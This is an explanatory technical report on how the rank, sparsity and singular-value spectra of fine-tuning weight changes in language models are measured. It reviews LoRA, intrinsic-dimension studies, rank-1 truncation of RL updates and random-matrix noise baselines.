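# Rank, sparsity and spectral structure of fine-tuning weight changes, and what they reveal

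## What is a weight diff, and how are its rank and sparsity measured?

Fine-tuning means further training a neural network that has already learned from a large, general body of data. Developers use it to turn a pretrained language model, which continues text, into one that answers questions, solves mathematics problems or refuses certain requests. Fine-tuning adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers, arranged in matrices, that its behavior depends on. Subtracting each original matrix from its fine-tuned version gives a matrix of changes called the weight diff, which researchers also call the update and write as ΔW. Anyone who has both sets of weights can compute it without the training data or running the model.

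A weight diff has as many entries as the model has weights, so researchers summarise it. Its rank is the number of independent directions in it, its sparsity is the share of weights that stayed the same, and its spectrum shows how the strength of the change is spread across those directions. Altaf (2026) observes in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* that a low rank suggests a small, targeted change and a full rank a diffuse one. Some researchers have argued from rank that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant is superficial. Whether the measurements support such conclusions depends partly on how researchers compute them, since two studies that both report "rank" may have used different formulas or measured different matrices.

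### One matrix before and after training

A language model represents each word or piece of a word as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Much of the computation in a layer is matrix multiplication. A weight matrix W with m rows and n columns multiplies an input vector x of length n to produce an output vector h = Wx of length m. The entry in row i and column j sets how much the j-th input number contributes to the i-th output number. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion weights, one such matrix is 4,096 by 4,096, so it holds about 16.8 million weights.

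Write W₀ for the pretrained matrix and W for the fine-tuned one. Then ΔW = W − W₀, and for any input

h = Wx = W₀x + ΔWx.

For an input x, the fine-tuned matrix gives the old output, W₀x, plus a correction, ΔWx. ΔW maps inputs to outputs just as W₀ does, so the same tools can be used to analyse both. The equation compares the original and fine-tuned matrices on the same x, but in a fine-tuned model the earlier layers have changed too, so a given matrix receives slightly different inputs than it did before.

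In full fine-tuning every weight may change, which gives mn trainable numbers for each matrix. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed. It freezes W₀ and forces the diff to be a product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

Here B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, r is a small number that the developer picks, and α is a constant that sets the scale of the correction. Multiplying by A reduces the input to r numbers, and multiplying by B maps those r numbers to the m outputs, so the rank of the diff can never exceed r. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the product is zero and the model begins as an exact copy of the original. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) gives the trainable count as mr + rn, or r(m + n). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and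 r = 16, that is 131,072 numbers, 128 times fewer than full fine-tuning would train. When training ends, the developer can add the correction to W₀ and run the model at its original speed. Because the developer chooses the limit on rank, finding that a LoRA diff has low rank reveals nothing about the task.

Fine-tuning methods differ in their training objective as well as in how many weights they can change. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate supplied answers by raising the probability of each word in an answer, given the words before it. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual RL objective as the average reward minus β times a KL divergence, which measures how far the model's answer probabilities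 have moved from those of a fixed reference model. Some recipes set β to zero. The paper studies rewards that a program can check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as preferred, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. Standard DPO does not need the model to generate new answers during training, so this report distinguishes it from RL. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) instead counts DPO as a form of RL, so a figure it gives for "RL" may come from a DPO model. SFT, RL and DPO can each be done with full fine-tuning or with LoRA.

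### Directions and strengths

The rows and columns of a weight matrix follow an arbitrary numbering, and a single entry rarely means much. The singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites the matrix in a more telling form, as a list. Each line of the list holds an input direction v, a strength σ and an output direction u. The strengths are the singular values, sorted from the largest down, and the directions are the singular vectors. In symbols,

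ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

with at most as many terms as the smaller of m and n. All the input directions have length one and stand at right angles to each other, and so do all the output directions. Feeding v₁ into the matrix gives σ₁u₁, a relation that Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, use to describe the matrix as a geometrical reshaping of space. For any other input, one takes the part of x that lies along each v, multiplies it by the matching σ, sends the result out along the matching u, and adds everything up.

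The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. If a diff has rank one, all its corrections lie along the same line u₁, and only their size and sign vary with the input.

The energy of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values. Rudelson and Vershynin (2008), in *Sampling from large matrices*, state that this equals the sum of the squared entries, so it measures the total size of the change. They also state that keeping only the k largest singular values and their directions gives the closest possible matrix of rank k. The sorted singular values, called the spectrum, therefore show how much of a change remains when one keeps only its strongest directions.

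### Three objects that share a vocabulary

Studies of fine-tuning often use the same words to describe results from different measurements. Some compute the spectrum of the weight change, ΔW. Others compare the spectrum of the whole fine-tuned matrix, W, with that of the original matrix, W₀. Others examine the positions of the entries that changed, without using the SVD.

The same edit can be correctly described as "no change in the spectrum", "a rank-one update" or "a highly sparse update", depending on what is measured. An artificial example is swapping two rows of a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix W₀ to produce W. This swaps two of the layer's outputs, which could damage the model badly, but W has exactly the same singular values as W₀ because reordering rows does not change them. The diff, W − W₀, has rank one because its only nonzero rows are the difference between the two swapped rows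 and the negative of that difference. The swap leaves 99.95% of the entries unchanged.

Fine-tuning can barely change the leading singular values of W₀ even when ΔW has high rank. By Weyl's inequality, adding ΔW to W₀ changes each singular value by at most σ₁, the largest singular value of ΔW. If the leading singular values of W₀ are around 50 and σ₁ is 0.5, those values can change by at most about 1%, whether ΔW has rank 1 or rank 4,000. Stable singular values don't prove that the update was small, either. Reordering all the rows of W₀ would change almost every entry but none of the singular values.

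Careful studies distinguish the weight diff from the matrices before and after fine-tuning. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compute the SVD of the pretrained matrix W₀, the fine-tuned matrix W and their difference. Zhu and colleagues separately measure how the singular values of W shift, how its leading singular vectors rotate and which entries change. Shuttleworth and colleagues compare the singular vectors of W with those of W₀ to look for strong directions that fine-tuning introduced.

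The size of ΔW must be measured separately, because doubling every entry of ΔW doesn't change any of the rank measures that follow. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026), a study of models for satellite imagery, reports the relative weight change, which is the square root of the energy of ΔW divided by the square root of the energy of W₀.

### Five ways to count directions

The exact rank is not very useful for a fully fine-tuned matrix. Training leaves almost every singular value slightly above zero, and the exact rank counts them all equally, even one a billionth the size of the largest. Researchers therefore use measures that account for the size of each singular value. Altaf compares five, and the table lists them with their values for an invented spectrum of 100 singular values, one equal to 10 and the other 99 equal to 1.

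| Measure | Formula | Value for the invented spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | number of σᵢ that are at least 0.01σ₁ | 100 |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ), where qᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ | about 88 |
| 90% energy rank | smallest k for which σ₁² + … + σₖ² reaches 0.9 Σσⱼ² | 81 |
| Participation ratio | (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴ | about 3.9 |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ² / σ₁² | about 2.0 |

The threshold count is the simplest. One per cent of the largest value is 0.1, and all 100 values exceed it, so the count is 100. The one per cent cutoff is a convention, and here the count is sensitive to it, since a cutoff of eleven per cent would reduce the count to 1.

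The energy rank, which Biderman and colleagues use, is the number of directions needed to reach 90% of the total energy. Here the total is 100 + 99 = 199, and 90% of that is 179.1. The strongest direction contributes 100 and each of the others contributes 1, so the energy rank is 1 + 80 = 81.

Roy and Vetterli introduced the effective rank as a version of rank that can fall between whole numbers. They divide each singular value by the sum of all of them to get its share of the total, then compute the entropy of the shares, which measures how evenly the total is spread. The effective rank is the exponential of this entropy, so k equal shares give an effective rank of exactly k. In the example, the singular values sum to 109. The largest has a share of 10/109, about 9%, and each of the others has just under 1%. The entropy is about 4.48, so the effective rank is about 88.

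The participation ratio and the stable rank both use energy, which gives the strongest direction much more weight. That direction has 9% of the summed singular values but 100/199 of the energy, just over half. The participation ratio is 199² divided by 10,099 (the sum of the singular values' fourth powers), or 3.9. The stable rank is the total energy divided by the energy of the strongest direction, 199/100, or 1.99. Rudelson and Vershynin value it because, unlike the exact rank, it barely changes under small perturbations of the matrix.

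So the same matrix can correctly be called both "full-rank" and "nearly rank two". A stable rank of 2 does not mean that two directions could replace the matrix, since the top two hold only 101 of the 199 units of energy, about 51%. Compressing this diff while keeping 90% of its energy would take 81 directions, which is its energy rank. The stable rank is low because one direction has far more energy than any other, while the threshold count is high because it also includes the many small directions.

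Altaf shows that the disagreement is systematic. Let pᵢ be the share of the energy in direction i, and define

R(a) = (Σ pᵢᵃ)^(1/(1−a)).

At a = 0, R(a) is the number of nonzero directions, which the threshold count approximates. At a = 2 it is the participation ratio, and as a grows without limit it becomes the stable rank. Raising a gives the strongest directions more weight, and R(a) never increases as a rises. The effective rank is slightly outside this family because it uses shares of σ, while the others use shares of σ². Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers (2022) prove in *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* that the effective rank is still always at least the stable rank and at most the exact rank. The energy rank has no fixed place in this order. For example, if all 100 singular values were equal, the energy rank would be 90 and the other four measures would be 100.

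A stable rank far below the effective rank of the same diff shows only that the spectrum is uneven. Judging whether either value is high or low requires computing the same measure on another matrix, such as a random matrix of the same shape.

The names of these measures are also used inconsistently. Rudelson and Vershynin call the stable rank the "numerical rank". Mukherjee and colleagues also report a numerical rank, but according to Altaf's reading, theirs counts singular values above a tolerance, like the threshold count. On the invented spectrum, the first "numerical rank" is 2 and the second is 100. Thibeault and colleagues use "effective rank" for a whole group of measures that includes the stable rank. The entropy formula also has more than one version. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) describes Roy and Vetterli's measure as an entropy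 over eigenvalues. Where those eigenvalues are squared singular values, the result for the invented spectrum falls from 88 to about 20. From here on, effective rank means the version in the table.

### Sparsity, and why it is not low rank

Update sparsity ignores directions and counts entries. Mukherjee and colleagues define it as

1 − (number of weights that changed) / (number of weights).

A sparsity of 0.8 means that 80% of the weights are the same before and after training. Sparsity here describes the diff, so a fine-tuned model with a very sparse diff may have no zero weights.

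The definition needs a test for when two weights count as the same. Mukherjee and colleagues accept any difference of up to 0.00001. Zhu and colleagues object that a fixed tolerance treats large and small weights differently, so they set it at one part in a thousand of the larger of the two values. A weight that falls from 0.00002 to 0.000012, for example, has lost 40% of its value, but only the relative test counts it as changed. The usual number formats also round every weight when it is stored, so a change too small to affect the rounded value looks like no change.

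Readers sometimes take "sparse" and "low-rank" as two words for a small change. They are separate properties, as two diffs for a 4 by 4 matrix show:

```
diagonal         all ones

1 0 0 0          1 1 1 1
0 1 0 0          1 1 1 1
0 0 1 0          1 1 1 1
0 0 0 1          1 1 1 1
```

The diagonal diff leaves 12 of the 16 weights unchanged, so its sparsity is 75%. It still has rank four, because each output number depends on a different input number. Its four singular values are all 1, and all five measures give 4. The all-ones diff changes every weight, so its sparsity is zero. But it has rank one, because it adds the four input numbers and copies the sum to every output, which involves only one input direction and one output direction. Its only nonzero singular value is 4, and all five measures give 1.

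The contrast is greater in larger matrices. A diff that changes every diagonal entry of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and nothing else has full rank, yet it changes only one weight in 4,096, so its sparsity is 99.98%. A LoRA diff with r = 1 normally changes every weight in the same matrix. A diff can also be both sparse and low-rank, as when a single entry changes, or neither, as when random noise is added to every entry. The only firm link between the two measures is that the rank cannot exceed the number of changed weights, and this limit matters only when that number is smaller than both the number of rows and the number of columns.

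Mukherjee and colleagues distinguish a low-rank update, which stays within a subspace (a limited set of directions), from a sparse update, which changes a limited set of weights but may still reach every direction. LoRA restricts the directions of an update but not which weights it can change. A sparse diff from full fine-tuning therefore gives no reason to expect that a LoRA of small rank could reproduce it.

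## How few directions are enough to get the benefit of fine-tuning?

LoRA works only if a diff with a few directions per matrix can do what the task requires. Some researchers have tested this by limiting the update before training and checking how well the model still learns. Others have let every weight change, then discarded most directions of the finished diff and checked what the model can still do. Both approaches go back to an older question of how many adjustable numbers a training problem needs.

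### Training in a random subspace

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) introduce the question in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* with a toy problem. In a list of 1,000 numbers, the first 100 must sum to 1, the next 100 must sum to 2, and so on for ten groups. This sets only ten conditions, so from any solution one can move in 990 independent directions and still have a solution. The problem's intrinsic dimension is the difference, 1,000 − 990 = 10.

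Li and colleagues estimate the number of conditions for a neural network by experiment, because nobody can count them by hand. Here θ₀ is the list of all D starting weights.

1. Draw a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, scale each column to length one, and freeze both P and θ₀.
2. Set the network's weights to θ = θ₀ + Pz, where z is a list of d numbers. All of them start at zero, so training begins at θ₀.
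3. Train only z.
4. Repeat with larger values of d until the network reaches 90% of the score of a network trained in the ordinary way.

The estimate is the smallest d that reaches the threshold. A threshold of 100% was impractical because the estimate then varied widely and could be nearly as high as D when the ordinary network was very well tuned.

A network with 199,210 weights that classifies handwritten digits had an intrinsic dimension of only about 750. Across 20 such networks, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24 but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33, so it seems to depend mostly on the task. When the experimenters assigned the digit labels at random, so that a network could only memorise them, the intrinsic dimension rose to 190,000.

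These networks learned from scratch. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the same construction to fine-tuning by setting θ₀ to the pretrained weights. For RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million weights, storing P for d = 1,000 would have taken 1.42 terabytes, so they used a structured random transform that can be applied without storing the matrix. Their best version also learns one scale for each layer and counts those scales as part of d.

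With it, RoBERTa-Large needed 207 trained numbers to reach the threshold on MRPC, a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, with about 3,700 training examples. It needed 774 on QQP, a similar task with 363,000 pairs of questions. BERT-Base, which is smaller and older, needed 1,608 on MRPC and 8,030 on QQP. Larger pretrained models generally needed fewer numbers. Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a RoBERTa model themselves and found that it needed fewer as pretraining went on. They conclude that models learn most of what these tasks require during pretraining, which leaves little for fine-tuning to specify.

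The 90% threshold is more lenient than it sounds. In the paper's own example, full training reaches 85% accuracy, so the threshold is 76.5%. If the task is a yes-or-no question with balanced answers, guessing scores 50%, so full training adds 35 points and meeting the threshold requires 26.5, about three quarters of the gain.

### From few numbers to low rank

Hu and colleagues say both studies inspired LoRA. They hypothesise that the change in each weight matrix has a low "intrinsic rank". A low intrinsic dimension does not imply this, for two reasons.

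An update can have very few trained numbers and still have full rank. Suppose d = 1, so the update is a single trained number z times a single random column of P. That column has an entry for every weight in the network, so sorting its entries into the network's matrices fills each matrix with random numbers, and a matrix of independent random numbers has full rank. One trained number thus produces a diff of rank 4,096 in every 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. By contrast, a rank-1 LoRA on just one such matrix trains 8,192 numbers, about 40 times as many as RoBERTa-Large needed in total on MRPC.

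The other is that a simple solution can exist without ordinary training finding it. In the toy problem, changing ten numbers, one in each group, is enough to correct all ten sums. Gradient descent will normally change all 1,000, because every number in a group affects the error equally and so gets the same update. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) presents low intrinsic rank as an assumption that LoRA makes, and adds that the fine-tuned matrix, W₀ + ΔW, may still have full rank. Whether full fine-tuning produces low-rank diffs has to be measured, and the next section covers those measurements.

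Hu and colleagues support their hypothesis with results from LoRA itself. They fine-tuned GPT-3, whose matrices have ranks of up to 12,288, by adding LoRA to two of the four matrices in each attention block, the part of a layer that moves information between words. On WikiSQL, a task of turning questions into database queries, accuracy was 73.4% with rank 1 and 73.5% with rank 64, against 73.8% for full fine-tuning. Rank 1 was not quite enough when they adapted only one type of matrix, as accuracy rose from 68.8% with rank 1 to 70.5% with rank 4.

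They also compared the input directions learned by a rank-8 and a rank-64 LoRA. The strongest direction overlapped substantially between the two, while the others mostly did not. They suggest that the other directions may be largely noise from training. This supports the view that a LoRA of small rank is enough for these tasks, but the comparison did not include a weight change from full fine-tuning. They did not expect small ranks to work everywhere, and write that a model that had to learn a language absent from its pretraining could well do better if all its weights were retrained.

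### Where small ranks suffice and where they run out

*LoRA Without Regret*, a later study by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, located the limit more precisely in 2025. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models using LoRA with ranks from 1 to 512 and compared the results with full fine-tuning. For every setting, they searched separately for the best learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. This matters because LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so using the same rate for both would put one at a disadvantage.

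In SFT on instruction-following and reasoning data, high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning learned at the same pace. Lower ranks kept up at first and then learned more slowly, and the smaller the rank, the sooner they fell behind. Baseten (2025), an AI infrastructure company, found the same pattern on a clinical note-writing task. Ranks 1 and 4 matched full fine-tuning on smaller datasets but began to fall behind at 30,000 examples, while ranks 8 and above still matched it. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, a public code repository, repeats the experiments on Qwen3-4B and also finds that LoRA can match full fine-tuning when data are scarce.

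In RL, even rank 1 was enough. Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of math problems, rewarding correct answers. Rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of RL training. Larger runs with Qwen3-8B on harder problems gave similar results, and the LoRA models also learned to write longer solutions in which they checked their work and backtracked.

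Schulman and colleagues had expected this from estimates of how much information training provides. In SFT, every word of a supplied answer provides some. In the type of RL they used, the only information an attempt provides about the task is its reward, which is about one bit if the answer is simply right or wrong. Their run on the MATH dataset used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so it supplied at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 LoRA for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million trained numbers, and earlier research had found that networks can store about two bits per number, which gives it a capacity of about 6 million bits. By the same rough accounting, at one bit per word-piece, Baseten's 30,000 answers of about 1,000 word-pieces each contain about 30 million bits, nearly a hundred times as much as the RL run.

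The argument depends only on how many numbers training adjusts, so it would apply equally to 3 million numbers arranged in some other way. It explains why a tiny LoRA can store what a model learns from RL, but it gives no reason to expect a low-rank diff when RL can change every weight.

Rank also doesn't fully determine what a LoRA can learn. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices. Thinking Machines found this clearly worse than adapting the MLP matrices, which hold most of a model's weights and process each word separately. A LoRA of rank 256 on the attention matrices did worse than one of rank 128 on the MLP matrices, despite having about the same number of trained parameters. In some settings, full fine-tuning also worked better than LoRA when each training step averaged over many examples, and raising LoRA's rank did not close that gap.

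### Cutting a trained update down to one direction

These experiments all restrict the update from the start, so training can adapt to the limit. A stricter test is to train every weight and then keep only a few directions of the change. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that keeping a single direction per weight matrix preserved nearly all of the reasoning improvement from RL.

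They computed the SVD of each matrix's diff, kept only the strongest term, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, and multiplied it by a factor α that restored the size of the full diff. They then added the result to the original weights. Since the size of a matrix is the square root of its energy,

α = √(Σσᵢ²) / σ₁,

which is the square root of the stable rank. For the invented spectrum of the previous section, with a stable rank of 1.99, α would be about 1.4. Real diffs need a much larger factor. In a model trained with DAPO, an RL algorithm for problems with checkable answers, the strongest direction had on average 19.3% of the size of the diff. That is less than 4% of the energy, and it makes α about 5. The test therefore does more than remove directions, because it also makes the remaining one about five times stronger than training had made it.

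The experiments covered several RL algorithms and models, mostly with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on six mathematics and science benchmarks. On average, the rank-1 models kept 99.17% of the fully trained models' performance. The result also held for a small model that learned a simplified form of poker by playing against itself. It won 65% of its games against another AI model, and its rank-1 version won 62%.

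Cai and colleagues describe this as recovering the gains from RL, but they measure relative accuracy, which is the rank-1 model's accuracy divided by the fully trained model's. An untrained model can score well on that measure. In one DAPO run, a checkpoint 5% of the way through training averaged 35.45% on the six benchmarks and the finished model averaged 53.38%, so the early checkpoint already had a relative accuracy of 66%. A relative accuracy above 99% would still mean that nearly all of the gain was recovered, about 98% of the gap between the two checkpoints in this run. But a relative accuracy of 60% may mean that none of the gain was recovered.

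The same test gave very different results for other kinds of training. The table shows Cai and colleagues' figures for relative accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Distillation means training a model to imitate another model.

| Training method | Average size of diff | Share of size in top direction | Relative accuracy, top direction only | Relative accuracy, top 90% of directions |
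|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the other model's answers | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% | 23.25% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% | 46.75% |
| Distillation on the model's own answers | 1.46 | 10.45% | 56.4% | 89.25% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.42% | 62.25% | 93.25% |
| RL (DAPO) | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% | 100% |

The rank-1 version of the SFT model lost more than the gains from fine-tuning. Its relative accuracy of 2.5% means it could solve almost none of these problems, while the model it started from, Qwen3-8B-Base, solved 62% of them after only 5% of a DAPO run. The rescaling probably caused much of this loss, since it made the top direction of an already large diff about 13 times stronger. But rescaling cannot explain the loss in the last column, where only the weakest tenth of the directions was removed. Those directions hold at most a tenth of the energy, so restoring the diff to its full size takes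 a factor of less than 1.06. The SFT model still lost more than half its accuracy there, so its diff seems to depend on many more directions than the RL diff.

With each row down the table, the diffs get smaller and the rank-1 models get better. A large edit may be harder to truncate than a small one, whatever training method produced it, so the table does not establish that RL itself makes the rank-1 models better. The learning rate for SFT was also ten times that for RL, and the models differ in their data and some in their starting weights. The share of a diff in its top direction predicts the rank-1 model's performance less well than the diff's size does. Distillation on another model's answers put a larger share of the diff in that direction than DPO did, yet its rank-1 version failed almost completely.

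Cai and colleagues also varied the strength of the top direction. Accuracy rose quickly as they strengthened it and peaked at about 0.7 times the rescaled value, which for the DAPO model in the table would be between three and four times its strength in the trained diff. When they tested other directions one at a time, the top direction did best, but several of the next strongest also improved reasoning substantially. The gain is therefore spread across several directions that push the model the same way, and amplifying one of them can make up for leaving out the rest.

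Such a small edit may be enough because the original model can already solve many of the problems if its solution starts the right way. When it continued from the first 20 tokens of a rank-1 model's solution, roughly the first sentence, it performed nearly as well as the fully trained model.

The top direction also changes in a regular way during training. Cai and colleagues fitted a straight line to its path over the first 40% of the DAPO run and extrapolated. The predicted model averaged 53.31% across six benchmarks, against 53.38% for the fully trained model. For GRPO, a related algorithm, the predicted model scored about two points below the fully trained one. The fit used accuracy on MATH-500, one of the six benchmarks, so the prediction was not fully independent of the test.

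### What the other directions do

The remaining directions hold most of the energy, and a test of mathematics alone could miss their effects. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, looked for them in two experiments. (RLVR stands for RL with verifiable rewards.)

In the first experiment, Ye and colleagues paused training every ten steps, kept only the top direction of the weight change so far, and continued from there. They did this with one model learning an arithmetic puzzle and another learning school mathematics problems. Both earned clearly lower rewards during training than models trained without interruption, but their scores on unseen problems were close. Ye and colleagues infer that the other directions mostly help the model earn reward on the training problems, and call this implicit reward overfitting. The experiment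 suggests that the extra reward was of little use, but not that it did harm, since the interrupted models did not do markedly better on unseen problems.

In the second, they applied the rank-1 edit once, with rescaling, to five finished models and tested abilities other than mathematics. Most scores fell. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO dropped from 53.4% to 46.7% on following instructions, from 86.5% to 83.4% on general knowledge and from 86.6% to 82.2% on a safety test. The main exception was a Llama model trained with RL and two rounds of SFT. Its safety score rose from 45.2% to 66.1%, perhaps because the edit removed damage from SFT.

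Ye and colleagues conclude that the weaker directions preserve a model's general abilities, but the rank-1 version probably scores lower because its amplified top direction does harm. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, apparently the starting point for one of the five models, scored 78.7% on following instructions, compared with 78.2% for the RL model and 74.6% for its rank-1 version. The general knowledge and safety scores follow the same pattern. The starting model has no diff, so it also lacks the weaker directions, yet it outscores the rank-1 version. Their absence alone therefore can't explain the lower score. The full diff may avoid the harm because its top direction is weaker or because other directions offset it. Adding only the top direction at its original strength and running the same tests would help to separate these possibilities.

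The paper also offers a mathematical reason why one direction dominates. For a single word-piece, the gradient of its probability with respect to a weight matrix is δxᵀ, where x is the input to the matrix and δ measures how the probability depends on each output. This gradient has rank one, and the RL gradient is a weighted average of such matrices. But an average of many rank-one matrices can have any rank, depending on how much their directions differ. The SFT gradient has the same form, yet the SFT diff in the table did not survive truncation. The argument would also need to show that RL makes the individual gradients line up.

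They also trained a rank-1 LoRA with RL and compared it with the top direction of a full update. The cosine similarity between the two matrices, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, was close to zero. The output directions agreed somewhat better than the input directions. So one direction per matrix can be enough whether it comes from training a rank-1 LoRA or truncating a full update to rank 1, but the two methods need not find the same direction.

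### When LoRA succeeds and truncation falls short

The two tests give different results in *How Does SAM-3 Adapt?* (Kazakov, Javat and Cakir, 2026). SAM-3 is an image model that outlines the objects a user indicates with a box or a phrase. The researchers fine-tuned it on five datasets, including medical scans and aerial photographs, and scored the overlap between predicted and true outlines from 0 to 1.

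LoRA scored higher than full fine-tuning on four of the five. On scans of the colon, the original model scored 0.790, full fine-tuning scored 0.860, and a rank-8 LoRA scored 0.865 while training less than 0.5% as many parameters as full fine-tuning. Even rank 1 was highly competitive. The fully fine-tuned diffs also looked compressible, with much of their energy in a few directions. Kazakov and colleagues rebuilt the full diff for the colon scans from its strongest directions, and the model's score rose as they added directions but stayed below that of the fully fine-tuned model.

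They rebuilt only the diffs of the attention matrices, so part of the shortfall may come from omitting changes elsewhere in the network. Still, the result shows that the success of a low-rank LoRA isn't evidence that full fine-tuning found the same solution in a less compact form. In the matrices they compared for the colon scans, 95% of the full diff's energy was in the mask decoder, the part of SAM-3 that draws the outline, while 98% of the LoRA diff's energy was in the vision backbone, which processes the image before the outline is drawn.

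## How many directions does an unrestricted update use?

A LoRA diff can't exceed the rank its developer chose, so only full fine-tuning can show how many directions training uses without a limit. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al.) measured full updates directly and found that they use many directions, although LoRA's success had suggested they would use few.

"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" analyzes a run that trained every weight of Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens (word-pieces) of Python code and saved the model at eight points. It uses this run because LoRA fell well short of full fine-tuning on the same task. By the end, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, against 22.4% for a LoRA of rank 256. After 250 million tokens, capturing 90% of the energy in the weight changes already took 10 to 100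 times as many directions as a typical LoRA has. The number grew with further training, and it was higher in the middle layers than in the first and last, and higher in MLP matrices than in attention matrices.

In one 4,096 by 4,096 attention matrix, it took about 2,000 directions to capture 90% of the energy in either the original or the fine-tuned version, and more than 1,500 to capture 90% of the energy in the difference between them. By comparison, most LoRA papers use ranks between 8 and 64.

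Biderman and colleagues also found that the spectrum of the fine-tuned matrix looked much like that of the original, and that adding weak random noise to a matrix gives the same result. They showed this by adding a tenth of one random 1,000 by 1,000 matrix to another, which raises the typical singular value by only about 0.5% and leaves the two spectra hard to tell apart. But any small diff, random or not, leaves the large singular values of W almost unchanged, so the similar spectra of W before and after fine-tuning don't establish that the diff is random.

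The paper's result comes from continued pretraining, which uses far more data than the instruction tuning LoRA is usually used for. The paper notes that shorter training might give lower ranks. It also notes that high-rank updates don't rule out low-rank solutions that ordinary training fails to find, and that reconstructing a matrix may take more directions than performing the task.

### What a random matrix would score

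Whether 1,500 directions is a lot depends on how many a matrix with no structure would need. A statistic's noise baseline is its value on a random matrix of the same shape.

For the stable rank, the baseline has a simple formula. Suppose the entries of an m by n matrix are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance s². The total energy is then close to mns². Random-matrix theory puts the largest singular value close to s(√m + √n). Dividing the energy by the square of that value gives

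stable rank ≈ mn / (√m + √n)².

The variance cancels, so the stable rank depends only on the matrix's shape. For a square matrix the formula gives n²/(4n), or a quarter of full rank. A random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix therefore has a stable rank of about 1,024, even though training has favoured none of its directions. The fraction rises as the matrix becomes less square, reaching 49% for a 4,864 by 896 matrix. Altaf checked the formula by subtracting one random initialisation of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, from another. For every matrix shape in the model, the measured stable rank matched the formula to within about 1% of full rank.

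The same theory gives a baseline for the energy rank. A large random square matrix needs about 51% of its directions to hold 90% of its energy, or about 2,090 directions for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. The attention diff that needed more than 1,500 is therefore less than 30% below the baseline. The baseline is about 130 times the rank of a rank-16 LoRA, so an unrestricted update with 10 to 100 times the rank of a LoRA is not evidence that the model learned something complicated.

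Shape may also explain part of the gap between MLP and attention matrices. Llama-2-7B's attention matrices are square, while its MLP matrices measure 11,008 by 4,096. A random matrix with the MLP shape needs about 71% of its directions, 20 points more than a square one.

### Five measures of the same update

Altaf applied the baseline to each of the five rank measures. The main example is an SFT run that trained all the attention and MLP weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B for three passes over 10,000 instructions with answers. The table gives each measure as a fraction of full rank, averaged over the model's 168 attention and MLP matrices. The noise comes from the pair of random initialisations.

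| Measure | SFT diff | Noise | Diff's distance below noise | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 0.973 | 0.996 | 2% | 0.976 |
| Effective rank | 0.816 | 0.928 | 12% | 0.846 |
| 90% energy rank | 0.541 | 0.716 | 24% | 0.590 |
| Participation ratio | 0.381 | 0.754 | 49% | 0.537 |
| Stable rank | 0.097 | 0.436 | 78% | 0.178 |

The threshold count barely distinguishes the fine-tuning diff from noise, which matches Altaf's first impression. But the stable rank, computed from the same singular values, is 4.5 times lower for the diff than for noise. The gap widens down the table because each measure gives more weight than the last to the strongest directions, where the diff differs most from a random matrix. On average, the top direction holds 4.2% of the diff's energy, compared with 0.6% for noise.

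Even without the top direction, the diff's stable rank is 0.126, compared with 0.440 for noise, so a single outlier does not cause the difference. Below the strongest directions, the singular values decline slowly, and this long tail holds most of the energy. Altaf concludes that an update has a few strong directions on top of a long tail. The same update can therefore be accurately described as both high-rank and concentrated.

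The diff's stable rank varies widely between types of matrix, which the averages don't show. In the query matrices, which help set how strongly each word draws on the others, it is 0.032 of full rank, or about 29 directions out of 896, where noise would give 226. In the value matrices, which carry the information that attention moves between words, it is 0.251 of full rank, or about 32 directions out of 128, where noise would give 68. The two diffs therefore use nearly the same number of directions, but the query diff is much further from what noise would give.

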